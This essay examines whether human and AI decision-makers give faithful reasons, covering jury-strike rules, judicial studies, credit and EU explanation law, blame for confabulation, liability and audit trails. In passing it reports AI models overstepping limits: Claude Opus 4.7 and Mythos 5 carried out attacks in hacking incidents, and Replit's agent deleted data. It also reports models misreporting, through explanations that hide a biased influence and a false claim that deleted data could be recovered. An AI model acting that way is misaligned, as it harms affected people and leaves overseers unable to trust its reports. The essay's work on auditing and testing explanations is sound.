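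The rule also treats some reasons as presumptively invalid because lawyers have historically used them to discriminate. These include distrusting the police, living in a high-crime neighbourhood and receiving state benefits. A lawyer who plans to cite a juror's demeanour must give notice, and the reason is invalid unless the judge or the opposing lawyer confirms the behaviour. The prosecutor who found the teacher distant would need that confirmation. This is a good safeguard against imagined behaviour, though a judge who shares the prosecutor's bias might see the same thing.

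Dropping the question of intent also changes appeals. Appeal courts usually defer to the trial judge on whether a lawyer was honest, because the trial judge watched the lawyer speak. In the Washington Supreme Court's *State v. Bell* (2025), the trial judge had allowed a lawyer to strike a juror partly because of the judge's own impressions of the juror's demeanour. The justices held that appeal courts must decide such cases afresh, because the question is what an objective observer could conclude, and a court can answer that from the transcript.

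### What the rule has changed

Washington's appeal courts have enforced the rule. In *State of Washington v. Amanuel Tesfasilasye* (Chief Justice González, 2022), the state's highest court reversed a conviction because of strikes against two jurors of colour. The Court of Appeals of Washington (2023) ordered a new trial for a Black defendant named Harrison. Neither court had to find that a prosecutor had lied or known of a bias.

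These reversals don't show whether lawyers now strike fewer jurors of colour or have just learned to question all jurors evenly and avoid the listed reasons. Finding out would require comparing strike rates from before and after 2018, preferably alongside those of a state that kept *Batson*.

The low threshold also guarantees some mistakes. A prosecutor may strike a juror because he distrusts the police, and would have struck a white juror who gave the same answer. The strike still fails because the objective observer could suspect race. The judges who drafted the rule made that outcome more likely by defining the observer as someone aware of past exclusion. According to the Jury Selection Workgroup's *Final Report*, most members of the group that advised on the rule voted to include that history in the definition.

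Such a mistake does little harm during jury selection, because the juror serves, the lawyer uses the strike on someone else, and nobody has called the lawyer a racist. After a conviction, it means a new trial in which witnesses must testify again, even though no court has found the first jury unfair. The rule makes most sense where the decision-maker had no strong entitlement to the decision. Few people would extend it to criminal guilt and convict someone because an observer *could* see a bad motive.

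Others think the rule doesn't go far enough. *Facile Racial Justice* describes a long campaign by scholars and judges to end peremptory challenges, and Arizona abolished them in 2022. In its *ASTC Position Paper on the Elimination of Peremptory Challenges*, the American Society of Trial Consultants calls the case for abolition unsubstantiated and prefers other remedies for bias. Its members help lawyers choose juries, so they have an interest in the outcome. Abolition would remove this opportunity for bias without anyone having to judge an explanation. However, lawyers would lose a way to dismiss jurors whose bias they suspect but can't prove.

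### Proper legal reasons for improper influences

Judges are supposed to be neutral, and they often have to write down their reasons. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn tested what influences judges' decisions. They gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal, and varied both a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant.

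The precedent had no detectable effect, while the defendant's characteristics played an "outsized role", according to a summary quoted in *Decision-making* (Bownds, 2017). Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The study had only 32 judges, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of precedent.

Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, studied how judges justify biased decisions. In one case, a landlord had delayed a tenant's move-in date, and Chinese judges awarded the tenant more compensation when the case file described the landlord as a person of poor moral character. The judges rationalised their decisions with a range of legal techniques. Liu and Li write that judges rarely reveal their real reasoning when they know that an influence is improper, which describes concealment more than confabulation. A judge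 who dislikes the landlord might instead find the tenant's losses more convincing as a result, and believe that only the losses affected the award.

Legal rules sometimes keep a real influence on a decision out of the written reasons. Chinese judges may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and in surveys most said that precedent played at most a marginal role in their work. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) reports experimental results that conflict with those statements. Following precedent is a respectable practice that many legal systems require, but a judge who follows it and cannot cite it has to write a justification that omits part of the cause of the decision.

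It is uncertain how far these results apply to real courtrooms. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) argues that experiments plausibly generalise only if they are fairly realistic and use real judges, because lay people behave very differently from judges on legal tasks. These three studies used real judges, but nobody's money or liberty depended on their decisions.

### Why written reasons are still worth requiring

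A duty to give reasons can improve a decision even if the reasons poorly explain what caused it. Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, ran four experiments with 184 Chinese judges. In the first, a poor man rushing his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle hit and injured someone, and the law required him to pay more compensation than he could easily afford. Judges who wrote their reasons before giving a verdict were more inclined to follow the law than those who gave their verdict first.

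Arguments in more formal legal language and a difficult but irrelevant question about a legal definition also made judges more cautious. Telling judges that law students would discuss their decisions anonymously had no significant effect, but this may have been too weak a form of scrutiny to matter. An appeal court is a more serious audience because it can overturn a judgment.

In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) later found that judges who wrote reasons first were significantly less affected by a biasing stimulus. Making them wait and deliberate had a similar effect, so the benefit may come from slower thinking rather than writing. When judges delegated the writing, as many do to law clerks, their biases became stronger.

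That last result raises a problem for a court in Shenzhen that uses a language model to draft judgments. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a judge making an initial decision, the model generating reasoning to support it, and the judge revising the text. Liu and Li expect this pattern to last. The judge loses the benefit of writing first, and the reasons come from a system that took no part in the decision. Those reasons may still be good legal arguments, but they can't be evidence of why the judge decided as they did.

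Written reasons also give other people something to check. An appeal court can ask whether the stated rule exists, whether the facts support it and whether the judge applied it to other litigants. A biased judge then needs a lawful reason that fits the case record, which rules out some biased decisions. In research described on Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial decision making* page, judges who had to justify their decisions in writing kept closer to formal legal norms and relied less on their own sense of fairness. Whether that is an improvement depends on the law they are applying.

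The same duty can therefore help a court check whether a decision was justified without revealing what caused it. A court could uphold the rejection of the applicant with the employment gap and never learn that her surname was the deciding factor.

### Reasons for refusing credit

In the US, applicants who are refused credit can obtain the specific principal reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender can't just cite its internal policy or a low score. Congress added this duty in 1976, and it covers decisions by people and by software.

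Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car lowered her score, the notice must include that, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against her, and other rules govern whether its use is justified.

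With a points-based score, the lender can find the causes by arithmetic, without an explanation from the scoring system. One method in the commentary compares the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 40 points for length of employment and 30 for existing debts, and the applicant scored 15 and 25. She was 25 points below the average on employment and 5 below on debts, so the notice should put employment first.

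A language model that reads a whole application has no such list of points. A lender could easily paste the model's own explanation into a notice, and it would probably look specific enough. But when two loan applications differed only in the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the same debt-to-income ratio as decisive in only one. A notice citing the ratio would name something the model had considered, but it could omit the religious detail that made the difference, and Regulation B forbids a lender to omit a principal reason.

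The lender would need evidence other than the explanation itself, such as the results of repeated runs with one fact changed. If these showed that religion had changed the decision, an accurate notice would be an admission of illegal discrimination, so the lender would have to correct the decision before explaining it.

### The procedure actually applied

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on what this means in February 2025. According to the Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet, and she asked how the company had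 assessed her. An Austrian court referred the dispute to the Court of Justice in early 2022, according to *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*.

The judges held that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, from datenschutz notizen, adds that general principles are also not enough, because the information must relate to the individual case.

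A company therefore can't satisfy the ruling with a plausible account of how credit assessments usually work. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that if the result the company told the customer differs from the result of the actual profiling, the company must explain the discrepancy too. This comes close to legally requiring a faithful explanation.

The Court also usefully suggested answering by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company can work this out by changing the data and running the system again. It shouldn't ask a language model to guess, given how badly models did at this in tests by Mayne and colleagues.

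Companies may object that such answers reveal trade secrets. If they do, the Court requires them to give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests. That body can then check an explanation against the system even if the applicant never sees all the details.

The right is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case, the same court held that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. If a recruiter actually weighs an AI's recommendation against other evidence, the decision may fall outside the rule.

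EU member states are also considering amendments to the GDPR, and the Council of the EU announced their position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the European Parliament were still to come, so the amendments had not yet changed the law.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

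The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for decisions that involve a person as well as a machine. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* lets people ask a deployer (the organisation using an AI system) to explain "the role of the AI system" and "the main elements of the decision". The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit assessment, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person thinks it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

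An employer could describe the AI's role from its own records, for example by saying that the system scored every application and a recruiter read only the top fifty. The "main elements of the decision" are harder to describe, because the phrase could mean the grounds that support a rejection or the factors that produced it. A model's own explanation might be enough for the first meaning, but someone would have to test it to satisfy the second.

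The consumer organisation BEUC favours a demanding reading, arguing in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must let people challenge decisions effectively. A false reason makes this hard, because the applicant will spend her appeal defending an employment gap that didn't decide her case. The Court of Justice gave the GDPR right a similar purpose, so it could read Article 86 the same way, though the wording is different. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) questions how much the new right will matter in practice.

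It isn't clear that anyone can use the right yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the high-risk rules. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the change covers systems used in employment, education and credit assessment. The rules that classify these systems as high-risk now start on 2 December 2027.

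The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so the article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But it gives rights only against high-risk systems, and the classification it relies on doesn't apply for another year. An applicant rejected in December 2026 could argue that the right already exists, and the employer could answer that no system yet falls under it.

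### Logs instead of reasons

The Act's logging duties require records rather than explanations. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep any logs they control for at least six months and to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system. Both duties start on 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit systems.

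A model can't meet the duty to keep records by explaining itself. If a log held only the model's stated reason for rejecting an applicant, it would contain nothing to check that reason against. A log of events can show that the system received a particular résumé at 10:14 and returned "reject", but it doesn't show why. Someone still has to find out whether the applicant's surname affected the decision.

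The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the times of use, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient where people and AI share the work. Many failures come from how people delegate tasks and oversee the work, and such logs may not show whether the recruiter read the résumé before accepting the rejection.

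Older systems may be exempt from these duties. If a private employer's hiring system was in use before December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Six months is also short compared with the 25 months for which US lenders generally have to keep records of consumer credit applications. A job applicant who starts to suspect discrimination only after a year of rejections could ask a European employer for the log of the first rejection and learn that the employer had lawfully deleted it.

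## Who is responsible when an agent is sincerely wrong about its reasons

A court can undo a biased decision without blaming anyone for it, as Washington's General Rule 37 allows for juror strikes. Courts can also hold an employer liable for the influence of motives its staff didn't recognise. In *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that an employer could be liable for victimising a job applicant who had complained of race discrimination, even if the interviewers didn't realise his complaints had influenced them. Such a ruling gives the applicant a remedy but leaves open whether the interviewers deserve blame.

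The reviewer rejected an applicant because of her surname but sincerely cited her employment gap as the reason. He might deserve blame for the decision, for his false account of it, and for failing to check whether names were affecting his judgement. His sincerity shows only that he didn't lie. Philosophers disagree about how much it excuses him.

### Awareness as a condition of blame

Neil Levy holds that people deserve blame for a wrong act only if they are aware of what makes it wrong. Caruso (2015) explains in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* that, in Levy's sense, people are aware of a fact when it is influencing what they do and ordinary cues would bring it to mind without a leading question. Levy thinks awareness matters because conscious information reaches many systems in the mind, so people can compare it with their other beliefs and values. Unconscious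 information can still drive behaviour, but people have no chance to object to it.

Levy applies this to a 2005 experiment by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen that closely resembles the hiring example. Participants compared a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise but had little formal education, and the other was well educated but not streetwise. Participants preferred the man whichever profile he had, and rated his strength as more important for the job. They were aware of this criterion, which Levy calls confabulated, and could check it against their values, but they were unaware of the preference for a man that had produced it. Levy concludes that the decision was sexist, but that participants who would have changed it if they had learned this were not directly responsible for its sexism.

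By the same reasoning, the reviewer is not directly to blame for discriminating if he would have reconsidered on learning that the surname had influenced his decision. He also has an excuse for giving a false account of his reasons, because he had no better account to give.

If hidden influences are common, this condition could excuse many people. Caruso (2015), in *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility*, argues that the condition makes people less responsible than we think. Levy agrees up to a point, but denies that ignorance of a cause is always an excuse. In a 1973 experiment, trainee priests on their way to give a talk passed a man who seemed to need help. Of those with time to spare, 63% stopped, compared with 10% of those told to hurry. Those who walked on may not have known how much the hurry affected them, but they knew they were passing someone in distress, and Levy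 thinks that is enough to make them responsible. Similarly, a tired reviewer who skims an application knows that he skimmed it, even if he doesn't realise how tired he is.

A common objection to the awareness condition is that we often blame people for what they failed to notice. King (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, gives the example of negligence, where people are typically unaware of the risk they create. Defenders of the condition can trace the blame to an earlier choice the person made knowingly. King replies that the same problem often arises at that earlier point.

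If the reviewer switched off a setting that hid applicants' names, knowing what it was for, he can be blamed for that earlier choice. If nobody told him that names can sway reviewers, there may be no earlier choice to blame him for. His employer may have known, though, and could have hidden the names.

How well ignorance excuses a reviewer also depends on why he lacked the information. Bortolotti distinguishes information people can't get from information they have but dismiss as irrelevant or resist because it threatens their self-image. A reviewer who has never heard of name bias has a good excuse. The excuse is weaker for a reviewer who has read about it but finds it too absurd to apply to himself, and for the hiring director who refuses to believe what she learned at a training workshop.

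### Agency without accurate self-knowledge

John Doris thinks philosophers require too much self-knowledge for responsibility. In *Précis of Talking to Our Selves* (2016), he accepts that people are routinely mistaken about the origins of their behaviour but denies that this leads to scepticism about responsibility. A review of his book *Talking to Our Selves* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* sets out the argument.

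Doris holds that behaviour expresses a person's agency to the extent that it expresses their values. A problem arises when the real cause is something the person would reject as a reason. In one study, office workers put three times as much money in an honesty box for coffee when a picture of eyes was nearby, but nobody would say they had paid because of the picture. If responsible action required accurate reflection on one's reasons, we could never be confident that anyone had acted responsibly, because such a cause might affect any decision.

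Doris therefore drops the requirement and locates agency partly in conversation. People ask each other for reasons, give explanations that are often false, and then tend to act in line with them. Someone who snaps at a friend and apologizes, blaming pressure at work, may be wrong about the cause, but the apology can still mend the friendship they both value.

On this view, the reviewer's false account doesn't automatically excuse the decision. Whether he is to blame depends on whether the rejection expressed his values. If he cares about equal treatment and would disown the surname as a reason, the rejection probably didn't express them, and he escapes blame for it much as he does on Levy's view. He is still answerable for how he responds when a colleague points out that he interviewed other people with similar gaps. He can reopen the application or think of another reason to reject it.

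However, it is hard to say what the reviewer values. Because people are so poor at reporting their own values, Doris infers them from patterns of behaviour. If the reviewer has turned away applicants with unusual surnames for years, that pattern might count as one of his values, and he would then be fully responsible for a bias he sincerely rejects. A critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews warns that some such pattern is nearly always available, so the theory may attribute agency too widely. In *The importance of awareness*, Levy avoids this problem by identifying people's values with attitudes they are conscious of, but then a biased reviewer benefits from having a flattering picture of himself.

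According to the review, hidden causes are also probably easier to guard against than Doris suggests. They are most likely to matter when people act out of habit, under stress or with little at stake, and people can often tell when this is the case. Someone reading his two-hundredth application of the week has reason to distrust his reactions even if he can't identify what is influencing them. That gives us a reason to blame him for failing to check, whether or not we also blame him for the rejection.

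### Reasons as commitments

A self-explanation also tells other people what to expect. McGeer (2015) argues in *Mind-making practices* that when we explain people's actions by their beliefs and desires, we are mainly teaching each other to think and act in ways that others can understand, and only secondarily detecting what is already in someone's mind. She compares this to playing chess. If your opponent makes a nonsensical move, you assume that one of you has made a mistake and settle between you who it was, rather than trying to work out what other rules he is following.

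When the reviewer cites the employment gap, he commits himself to treating similar gaps the same way. If he then interviews someone with an equally long gap, his colleagues can ask him to explain or correct himself without knowing what caused either decision.

Strijbos and de Bruin (2015), in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping*, apply this idea to confabulation. They imagine a shopper in the stockings experiment who wrongly says she chose a pair for its knit, but from then on buys only stockings with that knit and recommends them to friends. They think that by living up to her explanation, she has earned the authority to say what she prefers, even though she was wrong about what caused her first choice.

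Strijbos and de Bruin also describe people who fail to live up to what they sincerely say. A parent decides, after careful thought, that time with the children matters more than promotion, but keeps working late. Eventually the other parent stops listening to such conclusions and wants to see a change in habits. In another example, Sarah believes that all races are equally intelligent, but a test suggests she has an unconscious bias. They would expect her to take practical steps, such as changing how she handles job applications.

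On this view, the reviewer has little excuse once he has reason to suspect a bias. His sincerity doesn't help if he keeps citing employment gaps while treating them inconsistently, and he is at fault if he doesn't try to hide names or have someone compare his decisions. But the view is less help in judging the original rejection. He could make his stated reason predict his conduct perfectly by rejecting everyone with a gap. The first applicant would still have lost an interview because of her surname, and others would lose theirs because of a rule he adopted to fit a false explanation. Strijbos and de Bruin needn't approve of this, since they accept that the past matters as well as the future, but it shows why we can't judge who has wronged whom by consistency alone.

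### Blame for the false account

Even someone who accepts Levy's excuse for the decision might think that the reviewer should have known his own reasons. Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, argues that people have an obligation to know and state the reasons for their attitudes. If you say that Managua is the capital of Nicaragua, others expect you to be able to say why you think so, for example, that you read it on a reliable website. Answering "no reason" would suggest a problem with your belief. The obligation is rational rather than moral, so failing to meet it doesn't in itself wrong anyone.

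Keeling thinks people confabulate because they want to have met this obligation. Another explanation is that they want to avoid the embarrassment of telling someone "I don't know." But in studies by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, participants made up reasons even after the researchers told them nobody would read what they wrote.

Her account also explains why people might invent good reasons more readily for themselves than for others, though she acknowledges that nobody has tested this directly. In a related study, researchers told participants that they had scored either above or below average on a test of social intelligence. Those told they had scored above average had a higher opinion of the test. Participants were more willing to believe that the score had biased another person's opinion than their own.

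A reviewer's job also gives him a duty to the applicant and the employer, and an inaccurate reason can harm both. To give a better answer, he would have to say that he wasn't sure, but Bortolotti points out that people who confabulate don't know that they don't know. It is therefore hard to blame him for the first false answer, but easier to blame him for repeating it after someone has shown him how he treated other applicants with gaps.

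Bortolotti also argues that confabulation can benefit people. Having an explanation helps them see themselves as competent and coherent, and people who do tend to pursue their goals more persistently and use information better. Some of her evidence comes from patients with dementia or amnesia, whose inaccurate stories can help them stay confident and in contact with others. In hiring, the reviewer gets most of the benefit, while the harm falls on the applicant. These benefits may be a reason to correct the reviewer tactfully, but they don't justify leaving a false reason on the applicant's file.

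### Should machines have to explain more than people?

People explain themselves so badly that it may be unfair to expect more of machines, as John Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They think critics of opaque algorithms overestimate how transparent people are. When people justify a decision, they talk about beliefs, aims and reasons, and nobody asks them to describe the activity of their neurons. Zerilli and colleagues want algorithmic decisions to be explained at the same level, and think that demanding to see a system's inner workings can set a higher standard than is necessary or helpful.

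Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that algorithms should sometimes meet a higher standard than people, for example in automated transport. "I didn't see her" might be an acceptable explanation from a human driver who hits a pedestrian. If a driverless car hits one, engineers need to know which part of the system failed, because every car with the same software could make the same mistake.

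The two sides partly have different purposes. The level of explanation that Zerilli and colleagues prefer is suitable for judging whether a decision was justified. But someone who wants to know what caused the decision needs faithful reasons, and the experiments on planted causes show that neither people nor models reliably give them. Models also differ from people in two ways that support a higher standard for testing, though neither is a reason to take a human reviewer's word more readily. One model can repeat the same bias for thousands of employers, and investigators can easily run it again with a different surname.

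In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Uwe Peters (2023) argues that when people give reasons for their actions, they often adjust their later behavior to match. An explanation that is wrong about why someone acted can therefore still help predict what they will do. Peters argues that AI explanation systems don't regulate themselves in this way, and that their explanations may mislead people who expect them to.

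The claim is most convincing for a separate tool that explains another system's output, because the explanation never reaches the system that made the decision. A language model's own explanation, however, becomes part of its input and could affect what the model does later in the conversation. Wu's experiment provides some evidence that it does. DeepSeek-R1 was much less likely to accept a false claim about its choice if it had already explained that choice. Writing out its reasons seems to have made it more likely to stick to its choice, though for most of the other models it made no clear difference.

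In the investigations of hacking incidents, the models' conduct only sometimes followed their stated reasons. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked far less often once it learned that it lacked the permission it had claimed. But Mythos 5 kept attacking in situations where it acknowledged the harm when asked separately, so its answers poorly predicted its behavior.

None of these experiments tests the situation that matters most in hiring, where a model cites a gap when rejecting one applicant and then assesses another applicant with the same gap in a new conversation. Unless someone supplies the earlier explanation or trains the model on it, the model has no record of it. The model might still treat both applicants alike, because the same network assesses them, but its earlier explanation wouldn't be the cause. Peters's argument therefore holds for ordinary use across separate conversations. An employer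 could turn the stated reason into a written rule and check later decisions against it, but then the employer would be regulating those decisions, not the model.

How far people regulate themselves in this way is also uncertain. Participants in the police chief experiment changed their criteria to suit the male candidate. But each judged only one pair of candidates, so the experiment doesn't show whether someone who had publicly called education essential would have stuck to that if the next well-educated candidate were a woman.

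### When the agent can't make amends

An AI agent currently has no money or legal standing, so a rejected applicant can't sue it. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, which may protect future applicants but doesn't help this one. Someone else has to remedy the harm, whether or not the model was in any sense aware of the surname's influence.

The Scientific American opinion article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* warns that attributing agency to AI programs may shift blame away from the people who use or program them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had received wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers from the airline's chatbot. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held the airline liable because it hadn't taken reasonable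 care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate.

Blaming a person or company instead isn't always easy. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict it and have enough control over it. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. Blaming them for that behaviour seems unjust, and the machine can't be held responsible either. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility can't cover everything they do.

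The responsibility gap is narrower if people only have to foresee the general kind of harm. An employer or developer can predict that a hiring model may react to names, and can test for it, even if nobody could have predicted that it would reject a particular applicant. Similarly, the owner of a dog that bites can be responsible without knowing which visitor it will bite next. The gap remains for kinds of failure that nobody had reason to expect.

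Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), that people find someone to blame too quickly. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over the system, which protects the system's reputation. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

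A recruiter who has thirty seconds to approve each AI recommendation is in a similar position. Her name is on the rejection. The model's explanation pointed her to a real employment gap but gave her no way to see how the applicant's surname had affected the recommendation. It also makes her look careless, because it seems to contain everything she needed to assess the decision.

### Developer, deployer, user and operator

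Responsibility for the rejection depends on who could have prevented it, who could have foreseen it and who has the records to investigate it. These are typically different parties, though one person or firm may fill more than one role.

| Party | What it controls | What it can foresee | Records it can consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Training, safety tests and terms of use | Biases that appear across many uses | Training data and test results |
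| Deployer, here the employer | Whether and how to use the system, and who checks it | Effects on its own applicants | Applications, instructions, outcomes and logs |
| User, such as a manager who requests a shortlist | The wording of the request | Problems with that request | Usually only their own conversation |
| Nearest operator, here the recruiter who approves the rejection | Whether to approve or override it | Visible errors in an application | The application and the model's explanation |

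The strongest case is for holding the employer responsible first. It chose to use the system, benefits from it, and can compare how the system treats hundreds of applicants. It could have tested the system by submitting the same application under two names before rejecting anyone. However, a small firm might be unable to inspect the model's training and have relied on the developer's assurances, and the developer might have changed the model since the firm tested it. These are good reasons for the developer to share the cost of compensation, but weaker reasons to deny compensation to the applicant, who had no say in which system the employer used.

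The case for holding the developer responsible is that it trained the model to respond as it does, and only it can correct the problem for every employer at once. It may also have evidence that nobody else can get. Anthropic, for example, could compare Mythos 5 with a version that had received different training. A developer can fairly object that it sells a general-purpose model and can't anticipate every use, or that the employer's instructions caused the bias. Investigators could test the second claim by running the model with and without those instructions. If the bias appears either way, the instructions aren't its main source.

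A manager who tells the model to avoid applicants with foreign names is plainly responsible, and so is one who keeps using a system after learning that it avoids them. But a manager who asks only for a shortlist has little control over how surnames affect the model's choices. She also can't see other people's results, so it would be unreasonable to expect her to detect a bias that shows up only across many applications.

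Holding the recruiter responsible makes sense only if she had the time, information and authority to override the model. Otherwise she is in Elish's crumple zone, blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent. Operators who never face blame will approve even mistakes they can see, such as a misread date, which defeats the purpose of having them. But the threat of blame can't make a recruiter notice something that isn't visible in the application or the explanation.

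Each party can also blame the others, so the applicant may end up with no remedy even though several were partly at fault. One solution is to let her claim against the employer and leave the employer to recover the developer's share of the compensation. She then doesn't have to prove where in the chain the bias arose. Small employers may object because a large developer can write contracts that make recovery difficult. The arrangement is therefore fair only if the law limits what those contracts can exclude.

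### When trusting an explanation becomes negligent

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk, so it depends on what people could have known at the time. In 2022, an employer could plausibly have claimed to have no reason to doubt a model's account of its own decision. That claim became harder to make after Turpin and colleagues published their experiments in 2023, and harder still after Anthropic admitted in September 2026 that it had relied too much on its model's reports of what it believed. On some views, an employer now fails to take reasonable care if it relies on such explanations for important decisions without checking them.

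How much checking is reasonable depends on what it costs and what it might prevent. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). If *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss, then leaving out the precaution is negligent when

$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose an employer could spend €5,000 to test its hiring system with pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. It thinks there is a 10% chance that the system has a name bias, which would cost rejected applicants €200,000 in lost pay. The expected loss is €20,000, so if the test would reliably reveal the bias, the employer is negligent not to run it. Even a test that detected only half of such biases would prevent €10,000 in expected losses. But if a model is explaining why it picked one restaurant over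 another, so little is at stake that nobody needs to check the explanation.

An employer could answer that the 10% is a guess, since name bias varies between models and this system may have none. That is a fair reason not to assume the system is biased, but it doesn't justify skipping the test, which is how the employer would find out. A better defence is that the test would have missed the bias, so not running it made no difference to the applicant.

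The same standard applies to an employer that accepts a human reviewer's word about the employment gap. Nisbett and Wilson published their findings in 1977, so employers have had much longer to learn that people can be sincerely wrong about their reasons. Checking a person is harder, because a reviewer who sees the same application twice under different names is likely to notice. But when someone's job depends on the answer, an employer has little excuse for not at least hiding the names or comparing the reviewer's past decisions.

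## What audit trails should record and how overseers should test explanations

An employer can compare a reviewer's past decisions only if it has kept them in a usable form. An audit trail is a stored record that lets someone reconstruct and check a decision. A poor one uses a single file for the rejection, the reasoning that came before it, and an explanation that a manager requested three months later. When the applicant complains, nobody can tell which sentences existed when the reviewer made the decision.

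### A record in four layers

A better record separates material by when it arose and who produced it. For the rejected applicant, it could have these four layers:

| Layer | What it holds | What it can prove | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Actions and their effects | "Reject" returned at 10:14, recruiter's approval at 10:15, e-mail sent at 10:16 | What the agent did, when and to whom | Proof that the agent made this decision at all |
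| 2. Inputs, model version and settings | The résumé, the employer's instructions, the exact model and how it was run | What information the agent had | The chance to rerun the decision with one item changed |
| 3. Reasoning written during the task | The full chain of thought, or a human reviewer's notes | Which text came before the decision and could have influenced it | Doubts, plans and admissions that the agent wrote down |
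| 4. Later accounts | Each answer to "why?", with the question, the date and who answered | What the agent said when someone asked | Leads to test, and a stated reason to compare with later decisions |

The first layer of the audit trail should come from the systems the agent acts on, not from the agent. A mail server can confirm that a rejection went out, but an agent's own account may be wrong, as when Replit's agent was wrong about whether the data it had deleted could be recovered. Without this layer, an investigator may ask for an explanation of a decision the agent never made, and people and some models will give one.

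The second layer has to be exact. It must include any documents the model looked up and any summary that replaced an earlier part of the transcript. It must also include the precise model version, because a developer can update a model without changing its name.

The third layer should contain the original chain of thought, not just a summary. Even the original may omit something that influenced the decision, as the hint experiments found, so reviewers can't use it to rule out influences it doesn't mention. The fourth layer should include the exact wording of each question, since Mythos 5's answers changed with wording and timing. If a newer version of the model explains the old decision, the record should label its answer as an outside opinion.

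For an AI system, the first two layers matter most. Investigators who have the same model and inputs can generate hundreds of new samples of reasoning and explanations, but they can't work backwards from an explanation to the file that the model read. The order of importance is different for a human reviewer. The notes she made at the time are much harder to replace, because nobody can return her to the moment before she saw the application.

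Firms decide what records to keep long before anyone complains. ComplexDiscovery, which covers legal evidence and data, points out that retention policies determine years ahead which questions people can answer from a record. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 had not been published when ComplexDiscovery wrote in 2026. The EU's logging duties set only a minimum, and a firm could meet them with a record that lacks the detail needed to rerun a decision.

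### Rerunning the rejection

Suppose the reviewer is a model, it cited the employment gap, and the firm kept the first two layers. An investigator can test the explanation by resampling, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. She runs the original application 100 times, then 100 times with the gap removed, then 100 times with a different surname. The effect of a factor *f* is

$$E_f = p_0 - p_f$$

where *p*₀ is the share of original reruns that end in rejection and *p*<sub>f</sub> is the share after she changes that factor. The two shares would differ a little by chance even if the factor did nothing. With *n*₀ and *n*<sub>f</sub> runs, an approximate 95% interval for the effect is

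$$E_f \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0}+\frac{p_f(1-p_f)}{n_f}}$$

The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Version of the application | Rejections in 100 runs | Effect of the factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | | |
| Gap removed | 66 | 4 points | −9 to 17 points |
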